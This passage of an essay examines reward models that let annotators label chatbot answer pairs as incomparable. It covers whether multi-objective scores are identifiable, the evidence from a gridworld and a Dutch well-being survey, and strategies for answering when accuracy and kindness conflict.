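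A more serious limit is that different scores can predict exactly the same labels. If annotators judge a sufficiently varied set of pairs, their labels determine the total lead $S$ on every pair. With two objectives, the labels also determine the separate scores, except for which score is accuracy and which is kindness, and the scale of the conflict. The scale is undetermined because doubling every difference between the two leads and halving $\gamma$ changes none of the probabilities.

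Because of that second gap, the four probabilities can fail to show whether there is a conflict at all. Leads of 2 and 0 with a $\gamma$ of 1 give the same four probabilities as leads of 3 and −1 with a $\gamma$ of 0.5, but A is as kind as B in the first solution and less kind in the second. Keeping $\gamma$ below 0.71 excludes the first solution, but similar pairs of solutions remain below that limit.

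With three or more objectives, the labels don't determine the separate scores, even approximately. Suppose the third objective is brevity. An answer that leads by 2 in accuracy and trails by 1 in both kindness and brevity has a total lead of 0 and a $D$ of about 2.45. An answer that leads by 1.73 in accuracy, trails by 1.73 in kindness and is equally brief has the same total lead and the same $D$. A developer can change the scores of all answers in this way, to infinitely many alternatives, without changing any prediction. The developer can therefore learn from the labels that the objectives conflict, but not which ones do.

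### Assumptions and missing evidence

Drago and colleagues assume that the number of objectives is known, which they say only requires an engineer to decide which criteria matter. That assumption is reasonable for a car that has to balance speed and safety, but much less clear for chatbot answers, where length, format, tone and technical detail can all affect an annotator's judgment. Working out the number from the labels is also difficult, because finding the smallest number of scores that can represent a given partial order is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

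These models also treat incomparability as the result of a conflict between objectives, and don't account for missing information or ambiguous requests. An annotator who doesn't understand two explanations of a foreign tax rule might well press "incomparable". The model would then learn that the explanations have large, opposite strengths. A separate button for "I don't know enough to judge" would prevent some of these errors.

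Two options can also be comparable when their objectives conflict. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) gives the example of choosing between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Each bundle is better in one respect, but a shopper may prefer one, be indifferent or be unable to rank them, and the amounts of fruit alone cannot show which. This is a good objection to methods that infer incomparability from the objectives alone. It has less force against the four-label model, where the annotator supplies the label. But that model still makes "incomparable" the most likely label when equal and opposite leads grow large enough, and a shopper who trades apples for oranges at a steady rate would never find the bundles incomparable. The version with one objective would describe this shopper better.

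The only demonstration so far uses no human judgments. Drago and colleagues built a grid of 25 squares in which an agent had two objectives, to reach the bottom-right corner and to stay in the top row. In each of ten runs, a program labelled 5,000 pairs of 20-step paths using the same formulas that the researchers then fitted. The fitted scores recovered the first objective almost exactly and the general pattern of the second. When the researchers added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, some of its penalties showed up in the other two scores, as the theory predicts. The experiment confirms that the fitting procedure can recover two objectives when the labels follow the model, but it doesn't test whether people choose labels in this way. The researchers leave a thorough evaluation, including one with irrational annotators, to future work.

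As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of the model on human labels. Other recent work still lacks the separate label for incomparability that the model would need. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded preferences, but uses the same label for pairs the annotator finds about equal and pairs where the annotator is unsure which is better. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to compare stretches of traffic on several objectives, and excludes every pair without a confident preference. Those are probably the pairs on which the objectives conflict most.

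The closest human evidence comes from a survey about well-being. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, asked 2,050 Dutch adults to choose between their own life and an imaginary one with perfect health and social relations but usually less income. They could also answer "I don't know", and 26% did so at least once. These people took longer to answer, so most were probably not just clicking through.

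People in worse health were more likely to choose "I don't know". The four-label model would predict this, because the imaginary life offers them a larger gain in health, which only a larger loss of income would offset. But the survey had no option for indifference, so some of the "I don't know" answers may have come from people who found the two lives equally good. The survey therefore can't test whether people use the labels for indifference and incomparability differently.

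### Answering when the options are incomparable

Even a perfect reward model of this kind would leave the chatbot to choose an answer. Sometimes a third answer can avoid the conflict. A friendly answer that names the broken plot and the unconvincing dialogue could be as accurate as the blunt answer and as kind as the other. The economist Amartya Sen argued that someone with incomplete preferences should choose from the options that no other option beats. The third answer would beat both of the original two, so neither would belong in that set. Separate scores for accuracy and kindness make such an answer easier to find, since a developer can look for candidates that score well on both.

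If no such answer exists, the chatbot can offer both. A writer could read a frank critique and a more encouraging one and use whichever helps. Reading both takes more time, and the chatbot can't offer both when the options exclude each other, such as complying with a request and refusing it.

The chatbot can also ask the user a clarifying question. The user may be able to choose between answers that annotators couldn't rank. A writer asking for feedback, for example, may know exactly what kind they want. This works only if the reward model doesn't penalize clarifying questions, and a benchmark in *Diverging Preferences* did penalize them.

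Benavoli and colleagues give a theoretical reason for an assistant to ask a person what to do. They consider an assistant that judges its actions by several standards and treats one action as better than another only if it is better by all of them. They prove that if the person is rational, no other action beats letting that person decide. Several actions may be unbeaten in this sense, so the result doesn't show that letting the person decide is the only acceptable choice. The result fails if the person makes mistakes and the assistant is certain of their values, because acting without asking is then always better.

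Asking is also impractical in many settings. Wang points out that a self-driving car has to choose a path at every moment, weighing safety against comfort and progress, and its passengers can't settle each choice. Someone has to decide in advance how the car will choose.

One possibility is to pick at random. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that a coin flip is permissible between options that can't be compared, but not between options that are on a par, where a human should choose. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project Chang leads, with a grant for AI safety research, to build this distinction into AI systems. The four labels don't include parity, so a reward model trained on them couldn't apply Chang's rule.

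Wang looks at the stakes instead. Someone torn between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona can reasonably flip a coin, but that seems wrong for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. A developer can judge the stakes more easily than whether two options are on a par or incomparable. Choosing at random is probably harmless for two styles of feedback but needs a much better justification for two medical treatments.

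### Choosing by a stated rule

A developer could also choose a weight $w$ for accuracy, give kindness the rest, and train the chatbot on

$$\text{reward} = w \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - w) \times \text{kindness}$$

Users could even set $w$ themselves. Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives and scores that predict the labels perfectly, the best behaviour for any weighting of the learned scores is also best for some weighting of the true scores, though it may not be the weighting the user chose. If the learned scores understate the conflict between accuracy and kindness by half, a user who asks for accuracy alone gets a chatbot that still gives kindness a quarter of the weight. Someone also has to look at examples to find out whether raising $w$ favours accuracy or kindness.

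Setting $w$ to one half may seem neutral, but it ranks every pair of answers, including those that the annotators declined to rank. Burone and Decancq argue that no complete ranking can avoid a substantive choice of this kind. For each person in their survey, they looked for the income that, together with perfect health and social relations, would be as good as the person's current life. Someone who can't make all the comparisons has a range of such incomes, from a low end $L$ to a high end $U$. To rank everybody, the researchers reduce each range to one number:

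$$\text{well-being} = (1 - \lambda)L + \lambda U$$

They derive this formula from four conditions, none of which determines $\lambda$. One condition already assumes that a fixed $\lambda$ balances the two ends of the range, so the formula is unsurprising. The broader argument doesn't depend on it. If one person's range lies inside another's, their preferences don't show who is better off, but any complete ranking has to place one above the other or place them equal.

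The choice between the low and high ends of each range greatly affected who was ranked as worst off. When the researchers used the low end, 65% of the people in the worst-off tenth had answered "I don't know" at some point, compared with only 20% when they used the high end. Fewer than half of the people in the first group were also in the second. Many of the people ranked as worst off using the low end had ordinary incomes and wide ranges, so using it is less cautious than it sounds.

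A reward model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an annotator would score the blunt answer somewhere between 4 and 5, and the kind answer between 2 and 8. The blunt answer has the higher low end, but the kind answer has the higher midpoint and high end. A developer who always used the low end would train the chatbot to avoid answers that people find hard to score, whether or not they are bad.

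The alternative is to rank two options only when one has the higher value at both ends. In the survey, this rule still ranked about 88% of all pairs of people. Nobody has measured the share for chatbot answers, but if it were similar, a developer could leave the remaining pairs unranked and lose little training data.

### If the chatbot has to answer anyway

A commenter on the forum post *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* argues that incommensurable values are an implausible guide to action, because every action may trade one value for another. When a chatbot gives a writer a blunt answer, it puts accuracy ahead of kindness, whatever label the annotators used. Over thousands of such requests, the share of blunt replies amounts to a policy on how to weigh the two. On this view, the developer might as well force annotators to choose, then learn the weights from their votes.

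The chatbot does need some policy, as the objection says, but it can give an answer without judging it better than the alternative, just as people who can't rank two job offers still take one. Forcing annotators to choose would mix arbitrary picks with real preferences in the training data. With a separate label, the developer can train on the clear verdicts first and then choose a rule for the rest. Users can see and dispute that rule, and the developer can change it without collecting new labels.

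These advantages depend on how the developer uses the reward model after training it. If the developer adds up the separate scores and trains the chatbot to maximize the total, the chatbot will learn to favour the answer with the higher total, even when every annotator marked the pair as incomparable.
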